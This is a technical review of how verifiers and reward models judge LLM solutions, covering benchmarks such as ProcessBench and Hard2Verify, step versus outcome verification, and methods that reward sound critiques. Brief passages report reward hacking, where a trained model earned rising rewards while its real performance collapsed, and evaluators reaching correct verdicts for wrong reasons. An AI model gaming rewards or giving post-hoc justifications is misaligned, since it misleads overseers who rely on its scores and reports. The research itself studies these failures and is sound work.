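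The measure also puts step judging at a disadvantage, because it checks only the final answer. The researchers examined 90 solutions that reached the right final answer but had a step that a 7B reasoning model marked as wrong. In 44% of them, the marked step did contain an error. A verifier may therefore be penalized for giving a low score to a solution with a real error.

The two kinds of judgement worked best together, at 52.0%. The outcome scores, which judge whole answers, were close to 1 for many answers, and the step scores helped to separate these. To test this explanation, the researchers kept only the answers with an outcome score above 0.99 and chose among them by step score. This worked almost as well as averaging the two scores.

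Some verifiers are worse at choosing among answers when a reasoning model writes them. The 7B reasoning model solved 15 of the 30 problems in AIME24, a high-school maths competition, with one answer each. When it judged eight of its own answers to each problem, using both kinds of judgement, it solved 20. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B chose among 64 of the same model's answers to each problem and got 12 right. Thirty problems are too few for a precise comparison, but a process reward model that does well on ordinary solutions may not do well on those from a reasoning model.

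### Choosing, searching and revising

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark that measures how much a judge helps another model with maths, programming and instruction following. The paper tested ten judges, including both sizes of Prometheus 2, in three tasks.

In the first task, reranking, the judge picks the best of ten answers. The generator writes one of these "greedily", by always taking the most probable next token, and samples the other nine. The judge's score is

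h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy)

Here p_judge is the accuracy of the judge's choices, p_greedy that of the greedy answers, and p_oracle that of a perfect judge. If the greedy answer is right 60% of the time and a perfect judge would reach 80%, a judge that reaches 64% scores 0.2. A negative score means the user would do better to take the greedy answer.

| Evaluator | Reranking | Beam search | Revision |
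|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | −0.079 | −0.083 | 0.966 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 | 0.976 |
| Best discriminative outcome model | 0.113 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | – | 0.195 | – |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

Prometheus 2 picked better answers than random selection would, but worse ones than greedy decoding produced. This is consistent with its small gains in the other study, because a greedy answer is often better than a sampled one and therefore harder to beat.

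The best judges outperformed the best discriminative outcome model at reranking, but they were larger, with 70 billion parameters compared with at most 27 billion. No judge with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.04. In maths, judges about a tenth of the generator's size tended to make results worse. On GSM8K and MATH, no judge reliably beat taking the most common final answer.

Judges did better when they compared answers in pairs than when they graded them one at a time. However, Zhou and colleagues ran each pair in both orders, so ten answers took 90 judgements. Grading takes only ten, but the judges were too lenient, and the most lenient gave all ten answers equally high grades. The result could then be anything from very poor to nearly perfect, depending on which of the tied answers the user took. The unreported tie-breaking rule could therefore have greatly affected Prometheus 2's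 results in the earlier table.

In the second task, beam search, the judge guides the solution while the generator is still writing it. The generator proposes ten versions of the next step, the judge keeps the best five, and the generator continues each of those in two ways. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on labels for individual steps, outperformed every judge, including those ten times its size.

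Judges trained on complete answers might not be used to partial ones. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had the generator finish each partial solution before the judge saw it. This helped seven of the ten judges in maths and slightly hurt the other three, but in programming it helped only five. Unfamiliar input is therefore only part of the problem.

The third task tests the critiques themselves. The generator receives the judge's grade and critique of its answer and can revise the answer up to nine times. The score compares the final answer with the greedy answer or the judge's pick from ten answers, whichever is better. A score above 1 would mean that revision helped, but no judge scored that high.

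Zhou and colleagues read over 100 revisions to find out why. Some critiques praised an answer for being easy to follow but missed its mistakes, which gave the generator nothing to correct. Others criticized the style of a correct answer, which could lead the generator to replace it with a wrong one. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found a similar weakness in methods where a model critiques and rewrites its own work. For models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, two such methods did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

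### Outcome and step training on the same base model

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairer test of outcome training because it starts from one base model and changes only the labels and the form of the output. Of its four verifiers, one discriminative and one generative verifier learned from outcome labels, and one of each learned from step labels.

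The generative outcome verifier follows GenRM's recipe, so the study partly makes up for GenRM's absence from the other comparisons. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the training critiques, and the researchers kept those whose verdict matched the final answer's label. For the generative step verifier, they kept a critique only if its step-by-step marks matched the labels up to the first mistake.

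The main test used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, health and engineering. The generative outcome verifier was the most robust and was not notably worse than the others in any subject. The two discriminative verifiers performed about equally, and the generative step verifier was not competitive.

In a separate maths test with human step labels, those labels did help the discriminative verifier. Both generative verifiers beat the discriminative ones, with the outcome version slightly ahead of the step version.

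Lee and colleagues give several explanations for the failure outside maths. One is that errors add up over a long solution. If a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, a sound solution passes 86% of the time if it has five steps but only 54% of the time if it has 20. The paper proves a more general version, in which the average squared error of a step verifier's score, measured on a log scale, is at least

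(σ² − 2γ) × T

Here T is the number of steps, σ² is a lower bound on the variance of the error at each step, and γ limits how far errors at different steps can cancel out. The matching result for outcome verifiers doesn't include T, but only because the proof assumes that the variance of their error doesn't grow with solution length, so the result can't show that they work well on long solutions.

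The experiments partly support this. In subjects with longer solutions, the generative step verifier's advantage over majority voting tended to be smaller (a correlation of −0.61), while the generative outcome verifier's tended to be larger (0.40). The discriminative step verifier's advantage was almost unrelated to solution length (−0.06).

Another explanation is that step verifiers reject solutions that recover from a mistake. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, and the step verifiers did particularly badly on these. However, this group doesn't separate solutions that corrected the mistake from those where a second mistake cancelled it out. The solution to Tim's cable bill would be in this group if a faulty addition brought the answer back to $34. This test would count rejecting that solution as an error, even though rejecting it is right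 for anyone who needs sound reasoning.

The training data may be the main reason the generative step verifier did poorly, and the filtering of its critiques is a more likely cause than mislabelled steps. A critique of a long solution has to match more labels to pass the filter, so the filter removed more of the long solutions and left a training set unlike the test set. It kept 94,156 critiques for the step verifier, compared with 171,780 for the outcome verifier. The step verifier also tended to do worst in the subjects where solution lengths had shifted most. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct made mistakes when it labelled the steps, but that noise alone is probably not the cause, because the step verifier still performed well when the researchers randomly flipped some of the human step labels in the maths data.

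The results are therefore stronger evidence against this way of training step verifiers than against judging steps. They also come from one training run per model and cover only questions with a fixed answer.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the outcome verifiers were just recognising correct final answers, by keeping the last step of each solution and replacing the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. This made the verifiers much less accurate, so they do use the intermediate reasoning, even though they learned from labels for the final answer.

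### More answers or more checking?

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to divide it between writing answers and checking them. Singhi and colleagues found that their GenRM-style verifier needed eight times as much computation as majority voting to match it on MATH. They found the same pattern with other models and problems, although the size of the difference varied widely.

| Model that solves and verifies | Problems | Computation to match voting | Gain with more computation |
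|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to verify | AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double the accuracy, at 256 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained to verify | MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, at 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, at 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, at 16 times |

Some of these gains are tiny in absolute terms. The MATH test used 128 problems, so 1.7% is about two of them.

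Voting does well at first because each new answer takes little compute and adds a vote. With the 8B Llama model on MATH, voting stopped improving at around 128 answers. If the most common answer is wrong, more samples usually won't correct it, but a verifier can still pick a correct answer that appears only once. This is probably why verification helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement over voting of up to 30% on the most difficult level of MATH.

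Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing budget between the two. For a total amount of computation C, the best number of solutions S and the best number of critiques per solution V grew roughly as

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

A developer with ten times the computation should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

A discriminative verifier uses less computation than a generative one because it writes no critiques. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) argues that the computation saved can go towards generating more solutions.

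Newer work has not shown a clear advantage for checking answers on a small budget. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (November 2026) tests a verifier that checks a solution's steps and then certifies the answer or declines to. On 100 science questions from GPQA, the verifier used about as many output tokens as writing eight more answers would. A user can instead generate eight answers per question and accept one only when enough of them agree. This rule accepted answers to 35 questions, and 29 were right (83%). With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 92%, and the paper could not establish that either method was better or that the two were equally good.

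## Can they say which step is wrong?

A score is enough for choosing a solution, but repairing one, or rewarding only its sound steps, requires knowing where it goes wrong.

### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the Qwen team, is the standard test of this ability. It contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems, with 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, which average between seven and eight steps. An evaluator must output the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. ProcessBench counts steps from 0, so the right output for Tim's $42 solution, which goes wrong in step 3, would be 2.

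Three experts with doctoral-level maths training labelled each solution, with access to a reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more experts labelled it until three gave the same label. Solutions that never got three matching labels, about 30% of the total, were discarded. The experts found it harder to locate an error than to recognise a correct solution. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the solutions that ended up labelled correct but only 48% of those labelled faulty.

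The score is

F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

Here a is the share of faulty solutions for which the evaluator identifies the exact step that is wrong, and b is the share of correct solutions that it passes. F1 is the harmonic mean of a and b, so it is low if either is low. An evaluator that passes every solution has a b of 100% but an F1 of 0, because its a is 0.

Suppose a verifier's verdicts are always right but it has no idea where errors are. Given solutions of eight steps, it passes every correct one, so b is 100%. It also rejects every faulty one, but it picks the step at random and is right one time in eight, so a is 12.5%. Its F1 is 2 × 12.5 × 100 / 112.5, or 22. The same verifier would be flawless at Best-of-N selection. (Always picking an early step would raise the score a little, because many errors in ProcessBench come in the first few steps.)

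### No scores for the three models

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* leaves Prometheus, CLoud and GenRM out of its ProcessBench experiments. An appendix explains that these are trained outcome evaluators, which "cannot be readily employed to detect process errors".

This is a judgement about what the models suit. The researchers did not run them on ProcessBench and watch them fail.

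Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often any of the three models identifies the faulty step. Zheng and colleagues did not test them, and they are not among the 29 evaluators that Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran on a harder benchmark in *Hard2Verify*. They are also missing from the ProcessBench table that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues published in *GPRM* in November 2026, although that table includes GenPRM, a different model that judges each step. The case against the three models therefore rests on their design and a few printed critiques.

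### Getting a step out of them anyway

A user could ignore the score and read the critique. GenRM's maths critiques go through a solution in order, so a program could search for the first step marked as incorrect. This finds the right step for Tim's cable bill, step 3, but the wrong one for Carol's song, Jim's age and the square root of 53. The last three would count as failures on ProcessBench, although GenRM correctly rejected those solutions.

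Vote averaging makes it harder to find the wrong step, because an average of 32 scores doesn't identify one. The program would need a separate vote on which step is wrong. Suppose the error is in step 3, and 14 critiques place it there, 10 place it in step 4 and 8 place it in step 5. All 32 end in "No" and the score is close to 0, but fewer than half identify the right step. If the votes for steps 3 and 4 were swapped, the program would choose step 4 and the score would stay the same.

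CLoud's and Prometheus 2's critiques are less useful for finding the wrong step. In the problem about a number and its reciprocal, both CLoud models accepted the wrong answer, so their critiques identified no faulty step. Prometheus 2's feedback may not address the reasoning if the rubric covers something else.

Another workaround is to reveal the solution gradually. The verifier scores step 1 alone, then steps 1 and 2, and so on, until the score falls below some threshold τ:

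first wrong step = the smallest k for which r(x, [y₁, …, y_k]) < τ

General models can work this way if the prompt asks about the newest step. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 60.0 on ProcessBench when it judged each step separately, with only the earlier steps as context, and 45.0 when it judged all the steps at once.

GenRM, however, is asked whether the answer is correct, and an unfinished solution has no answer. If the solution so far is only "Tim pays $60 for cable", "No" is a reasonable reply. A verifier that replied "No" to every unfinished solution would always name step 1 as wrong, even for correct solutions, and its F1 would be 0. Prometheus 2 might likewise give a low grade to any incomplete response. CLoud has no obvious threshold, since its scores have no fixed zero, and a change in score from one step to the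 next might only reflect how complete the answer has become.

These are predictions, because nobody seems to have run the experiment. The closest evidence is Prometheus 2's poor result in beam search on the JETTS benchmark. A second model could complete each partial solution before the verifier sees it, but that model might correct the error while doing so, as happens with rollouts.

Hiding the later steps also hurts evaluators designed to judge individual steps. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that, without the later steps, the evaluator located the first error in 49.2% of cases and named the wrong step in 37.6%. With the full solution, it named the wrong step in 15.7%. They attribute this largely to detours, which look like mistakes until a later step uses them. This is compatible with the gain from separate judgements, since an evaluator can be given the whole solution and still judge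 one step at a time.

The user could also ask directly which step is wrong. Prometheus 2 lets the user write the rubric, so a grade of 1 could mean "the first error is in step 1", a grade of 2 "the first error is in step 2", and so on. But five grades are too few for an eight-step solution, and Prometheus 2 has learned that a higher grade means a better response. The question would also take GenRM outside its training, where every verification ended in "Yes" or "No". CLoud's reward layer can't output a meaningful step number.

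CLoud's language layer could still name the wrong step in words, but the underlying Llama 3 model may not be able to find it. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to find the first wrong step, its average F1 was 11.1, half that of the random guesser with perfect verdicts. On GSM8K, it identified the right step in 42.5% of the faulty solutions but judged only 7.8% of the correct ones to be error-free. The 70B version averaged 29.1. Neither model had CLoud's training, which could make them better or worse at this.

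Rewording the prompt has unpredictable effects even on newer models. Pandit and colleagues compared a prompt that asks for the first wrong step with one that asks for a "yes" or "no" on every step, taking the first "no" as the first wrong step. Asking about every step raised F1 for 12 models and lowered it for 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 10 points, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B lost nearly 12.

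### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer checker can't detect errors that cancel out. Suppose a solution to Tim's problem prices the Hulu and Disney Plus bundle at $18 instead of $16, and Netflix at $8 instead of $10. The total is still $26, so the answer is still $34. A ProcessBench annotator would mark whichever wrong price came first.

ProcessBench shows how often solutions with right final answers contain wrong steps, because the team sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers before experts examined the steps.

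| Source of problems | Solutions with the right answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share | Highest possible F1 for a verifier that passes every right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 98 |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% | 91 |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% | 86 |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% | 79 |

The last column is calculated from the annotations, assuming a verifier that judges final answers perfectly and always names the right step when it rejects a solution. On Omni-MATH, such a verifier would pass all the correct solutions but catch only 500 of the 759 faulty ones, or 66%, for an F1 of 79.

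The shares come from open models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters, so newer models may differ. They also leave out solutions the experts couldn't agree on. The trend with difficulty seems more reliable, because Zheng and colleagues found it in every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the rest.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same trend by having people check solutions by hand. They counted a solution as a false positive if it had the right answer but flawed reasoning, though annotators could overlook minor slips that did not affect the answer. On AIME competition problems, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a higher false positive rate than a specialised maths model with only 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it skipped steps and made logical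 errors.

Their examples show how a wrong step can still leave the answer correct. One solution needs the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculates the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. In another, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct describes in seven steps how to approach a problem, calculates nothing, and then gives the right answer, 245.

Sampling more solutions and choosing among them with a reward model did not eliminate false positives. The gap between accuracy measured by an answer checker and by people persisted as the number of solutions grew. GPT-4o and two open 70B-class models, prompted as judges, also struggled to recognise false positives in a test of 453 solutions.

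GenRM's training recipe can make a verifier worse at detecting wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Suppose Gemini writes eight critiques of the solution with the $18 bundle, and three catch the wrong prices and end in "No". The answer checker's label is "Yes", so the filter discards those three sound critiques and keeps the five that missed the errors. The verifier then learns to imitate critiques that approve wrong prices. If five of the eight had caught the errors, GenRM's majority rule would have removed the whole solution. The verifier would then not learn from the bad critiques, but its training data would still contain no example of a right answer rejected for its reasoning.

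The labels also affect the score. Suppose that a certain mistake appears in 100 training solutions and that 34 of them reach the right answer anyway, which is roughly the proportion among ProcessBench's faulty Omni-MATH solutions. If the verifier recognises the mistake but can't tell which solutions recover from it, its average loss on the verdict is

−[0.34 × log p + 0.66 × log(1 − p)]

where p is the probability it gives to "Yes". The loss is lowest when p is 0.34, so training pushes the verifier towards a 34% chance of "Yes" for solutions that it has every reason to consider unsound. As an estimate of whether the final answer is right, 34% is accurate.

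This probably did little harm to GenRM, whose maths training used GSM8K, where false positives are rare. It would matter more if a developer applied the same method to olympiad problems. In a sample like the one from Omni-MATH, more than half of the "Yes" labels would go to solutions with faulty reasoning. CLoud and Prometheus 2 don't get their labels from an answer checker, so a labelling model that detected the faulty reasoning could give such a solution a lower score.

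### Step location in late 2026

In the *GPRM* table of November 2026, the highest ProcessBench score is still the 87.9 that OpenAI's o1-mini achieved in 2024. The paper's own 14B model scores 75.8. Such tables rarely include the newest large models, so they don't show the best score now possible. Much of the recent work uses harder tests.

Hard2Verify is one of these. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended response. Experts then spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it lacked adequate support or relied on an earlier error. Only 42 of the solutions were correct throughout.

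The results show separately whether an evaluator notices that a solution is wrong and whether it finds the mistake. In the table, each evaluator's verdict and the step it marks as the first wrong one come from the same set of step judgements. For the four generative models, the share with the right step is calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Evaluator | Correct solutions passed | Faulty solutions rejected | Faulty solutions with the right step named | F1 for the first wrong step |
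|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 68% | 75.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 80% | 51% | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 51% | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 77% | 42% | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 56% | 78% | 28% | 37.3 |

GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 faulty solutions, but in 41 of those 148, the first step it marked as wrong was not the first one the experts marked. The same mismatch occurred in 55 of the 122 faulty solutions that gpt-oss-20B rejected. Accurate verdicts are therefore weak evidence that a model can locate errors, even when it has to judge every step.

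The last row is a discriminative process reward model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score fell even further, from 58.0 to 2.5, because it marked nearly everything as correct and identified the right step in only two of the faulty solutions. Pandit and colleagues found that weak evaluators are generally lenient in this way.

Longer reasoning helped more than extra votes. When gpt-oss-120B went from low to high reasoning effort, its F1 for labelling individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort judgements barely improved gpt-oss-20B. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking steps is a sequential task, so several rushed judgements can't replace a careful one. If so, averaging many short critiques, as GenRM does, may help less with locating errors than with selection.

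Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly with newer models. GPT-5-Mini marked 67% of the wrong steps in the original study. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini caught around 90% of the errors with the benchmark's ordinary prompt. These figures don't count false alarms, so they aren't comparable with the F1 scores above.

University-level proofs remain harder. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluators on 888 proofs, chosen to favour those on which an automatic verifier had given inconsistent verdicts. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55% when its explanation and the location of the error also had to match the experts' analysis. The same requirement lowered its combined score for valid and invalid proofs from 76.0 to 64.9. The best model under that requirement,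 DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1.

Kong and colleagues also question whether evaluators should be judged on finding the first error. A proof may have a notation slip in step 2 and a fatal gap in step 9. ProcessBench's format could mark an evaluator wrong for ignoring the slip and reporting the gap, even though the gap is the error that matters. Kong and colleagues therefore had annotators record the first fatal error separately from errors that a small correction would fix.

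Some disagreements about which step is wrong may arise from different definitions of an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier whose training labels mark the first step without a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. The verifier should therefore flag an error earlier than ProcessBench's annotators when a step is true but unsupported. The researchers suspect that this explains most of the verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, though they haven't tested this directly.

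Researchers have begun running similar tests outside maths. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) measures how often a model identifies the first bad step taken by an AI agent that uses software tools. On Agent Error Bench, another such test, the 14B GPRM model located the earliest error in 54% of cases, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1 with a direct prompt.

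## Do correct verdicts rest on correct reasons?

GenRM correctly rejected the solution about the square root of 53 but identified a true step as the error. A few examples can't show how often an evaluator is right for the wrong reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), of Alibaba's Qwen team, measured this rate for 19 language models in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*.

### Matching a model's reasons with human ones

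The study uses HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which experts compare two answers to a request and explain their choice. The explanations are free text, so the researchers had GPT-5 split them into points, each describing one specific fault. GPT-5 also merged duplicates and dropped vague remarks such as "The response is perfectly helpful". The researchers kept only comparisons with three to seven points. The resulting 1,000 comparisons average 4.4 points each and cover general chat, code, technical subjects and multilingual tasks.

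The model under test reads the request and both answers, lists its five main reasons in order of importance, and picks a winner. A second model then scores how well each reason matches each human point, from 0 to 1. A reason that identifies the same fault with the same evidence gets a 1, and a vague one gets a 0. Each reason can count towards only one human point, so a broad complaint can't earn credit for several. Of all the possible pairings, the researchers use the one with the highest total:

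rationale consistency = average of (highest total match score / number of human points)

If a model fully matches one of four human points and half-matches another, its score for that comparison is 1.5 / 4, or 0.375.

In one comparison, a user asks for powerful ads for something called Tips, based on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The experts preferred answer B and made four points. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o3 also chose B.

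| Experts' point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A's ads exceed 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |

o3-mini gave B credit for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that describes the ads as under 100 characters, but didn't check their length. Both models get full marks for the verdict, but o3-mini scores 0% for its reasons and o3 scores 75%.

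Across all 1,000 comparisons, even the best models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Although their verdicts were about equally accurate, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3. Gemini 3 Flash also scored well below Gemini 3 Pro on rationale consistency, while matching it on verdict accuracy.

The measure seems stable. Replacing the model that does the matching barely changed the scores, and the evaluated models ranked in a similar order on 207 creative-writing comparisons that other people had annotated.

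Rationale consistency measures the share of the human points that a model recovers, not whether its other reasons are true. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the model's reasons are false, and a model that found all four points about the ads and invented a fifth would still score 100%. Wang and colleagues also don't report how well one expert's points match another's, so it is unclear how high a realistic score could be.

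Reaching a correct verdict for wrong reasons has been called "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually describes a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Here it doesn't imply any intent to deceive.

### How training on verdicts changes the reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained evaluators by reinforcement learning on HelpSteer3, rewarding one version for correct verdicts alone and another for correct verdicts with correct reasons. The table gives the rationale consistency of each.

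| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse on both sets. The two trained versions earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts throughout training, so a developer watching only that reward would not have noticed that the reasons had become worse.

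Training on verdicts also changed the kinds of reasons the model gave. The share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from about 18% to 62%. The model also made more points about style and more claims that nobody could check against the answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model often picked the winner first and then praised it. Training doesn't preserve careful checking, because checking takes work and does little to raise a reward that depends on a choice between two answers.

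Their remedy is to multiply the two rewards:

R = R_outcome × R_rationale

R_outcome is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so good reasons earn nothing if the verdict is wrong. R_rationale is a measure called average precision, which gives more credit for matches near the top of the list:

R_rationale = (sum of P@k over the places k that hold a match) / number of human points

P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match a human point. Suppose there are four human points, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. P@1 is 1 and P@3 is 2/3, so the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons matched instead, the reward would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16.

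With this reward, rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 rose from 25% to 37%. The training data also came from HelpSteer3, so part of the gain may come from learning what its annotators tend to mention. On creative writing, the trained model scored only 1.4 points above the untrained one.

The verdicts became more accurate too. The table gives results on JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which tests whether an evaluator can detect subtle differences between answers without being influenced by their style. Qwen3-30B-A3B is the larger of the two models the researchers trained.

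| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | Its maths part | JudgeBench | Its maths part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts only | 83.6% | 92.6% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts and reasons | 86.7% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts only | 84.9% | 95.9% | 75.7% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts and reasons | 87.1% | 95.5% | 82.0% | 82.1% |

The larger model scored 87.1% and 82.0%, the best overall results in the study's comparison, but it did not improve in maths. Its biggest improvement was on JudgeBench's coding questions, where it rose from 76.2% to 95.2%, a gain of eight pairs out of 42.

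The researchers also used each version of the larger evaluator to train another language model by RLHF, then tested the resulting models on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult prompts. The model trained with the verdict-only evaluator scored 62.0% on creative writing and 19.1% on the other prompts. The model trained with the evaluator that had also been trained on reasons scored 69.1% and 21.2%. The creative-writing gain is well outside the margins of error, but the intervals for the other prompts overlap.

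In a later comparison, Li and colleagues found no advantage for this method. Averaged over seven benchmarks, it scored 65.9% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the same as training on verdicts alone. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, it scored slightly lower, at 66.6% against 67.4%. But the method needs human explanations, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs, while the verdict-only version used them all. Rewarding reasons may therefore still be useful, but a small set of explained pairs may be worth no more than a larger set of plain verdicts.

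### Other ways to check a critique

Four other methods from 2026 also supervise the critique, and they differ mainly in what they compare it with. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference judgement. RM-NLHF, introduced in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, uses human critiques and a model that learns to substitute for them. DeCert, presented in *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026), needs no reference explanation. EnGRICH (Li and colleagues) generates a list of points that a good critique should cover.

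| Method | What the critique is checked against | One measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| R-Align | A reference judgement, usually written by a model | Unsound critiques among correct verdicts: 29.2%, against 46.9% with verdict-only training |
| RM-NLHF | The core points of a human critique, or a prediction of that match | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks: 66.3%, against 65.9% with verdict-only training |
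| DeCert | The two answers, and the critique's own logic | JudgeBench, both orders right: 52.0%, against 48.3% with verdict-only training |
| EnGRICH | Points generated by a model that learned from human critiques | Unsound critiques among correct verdicts: 17.1%, against 25.8% without the critique reward |

These effects come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The RM-NLHF figures are from Li and colleagues' comparison using the 4-billion-parameter model. With the larger Gemma model, RM-NLHF scored slightly below verdict-only training.

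**R-Align** has a second model pick out the reasons in the reference that decided the verdict, then check whether the critique identifies them. The evaluator gets a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and its critique passes this check. In the paper's example, a user's presentation has gone badly, and the better reply offers sympathy. A critique that prefers this reply for its bullet points would fail.

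Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with a failed critique "spurious correctness". Training on verdicts alone raised its rate on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The rate fell from 45.8% to 44.6% for the 8-billion-parameter version, so verdict training doesn't always make critiques worse. R-Align lowered the rate for both models.

Critiques may matter even when only the verdict is used. In one comparison, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, another generative evaluator, had almost the same verdict accuracy on three benchmarks, but RRM-32B's spurious correctness was much higher, at 59.0% on HelpSteer3. When each served as the reward model for training a third model, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B earned rising rewards as its real performance collapsed. The two evaluators may differ in other ways, so this comparison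 alone can't establish that bad reasons caused the collapse.

The R-Align references are also weak evidence in one respect, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote them and, for datasets that had only labels, was given the correct verdict beforehand. It also compared critiques with these references in the tests. Its own critiques had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on all three benchmarks, which may be partly because the same model wrote the references and made the comparisons.

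**RM-NLHF** gives a correct verdict a bonus if the critique's main points match those of a human critique with an F1 above 0.5. Because human critiques are scarce, it trains another model to predict the total reward from the request, the answers and the evaluator's critique. This model supplies rewards for pairs that have only a label. RM-NLHF keeps updating it during training because the critiques change as the evaluator learns.

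They chose to use human critiques after testing the obvious alternative of asking a language model whether a critique is sound. On 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% correctly when it assessed them directly, and 92% when it compared their core points with a human critique. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. These differences are large, even though the sample is tiny.

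**DeCert** also does without reference explanations, but it breaks the task into smaller checks. A model first splits the critique into individual claims and records which claims depend on which. DeCert then calculates three scores from 0 to 1:

- *Soundness* is high if the evidence supports the claims and the conclusions follow from them. A conclusion is only as reliable as its weakest premise.
- *Coverage* is high if the critique deals with the important differences between the answers. Another model lists these differences without seeing the critique.
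- *Decision support* is high if the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

Decision support is calculated by assuming the worst case for anything the critique leaves out. Suppose accuracy counts for 70% of the decision and style for 30%, and a critique shows that answer A has much better style but doesn't discuss accuracy. The worst case is that A is much less accurate, which gives a balance of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Converting this to a scale from 0 to 1 gives a score of (1 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.3, so the critique only weakly supports choosing A.

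The overall quality is the geometric mean of the three scores, so high scores can't make up for a very low one. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.43, whereas their ordinary average is 0.63.

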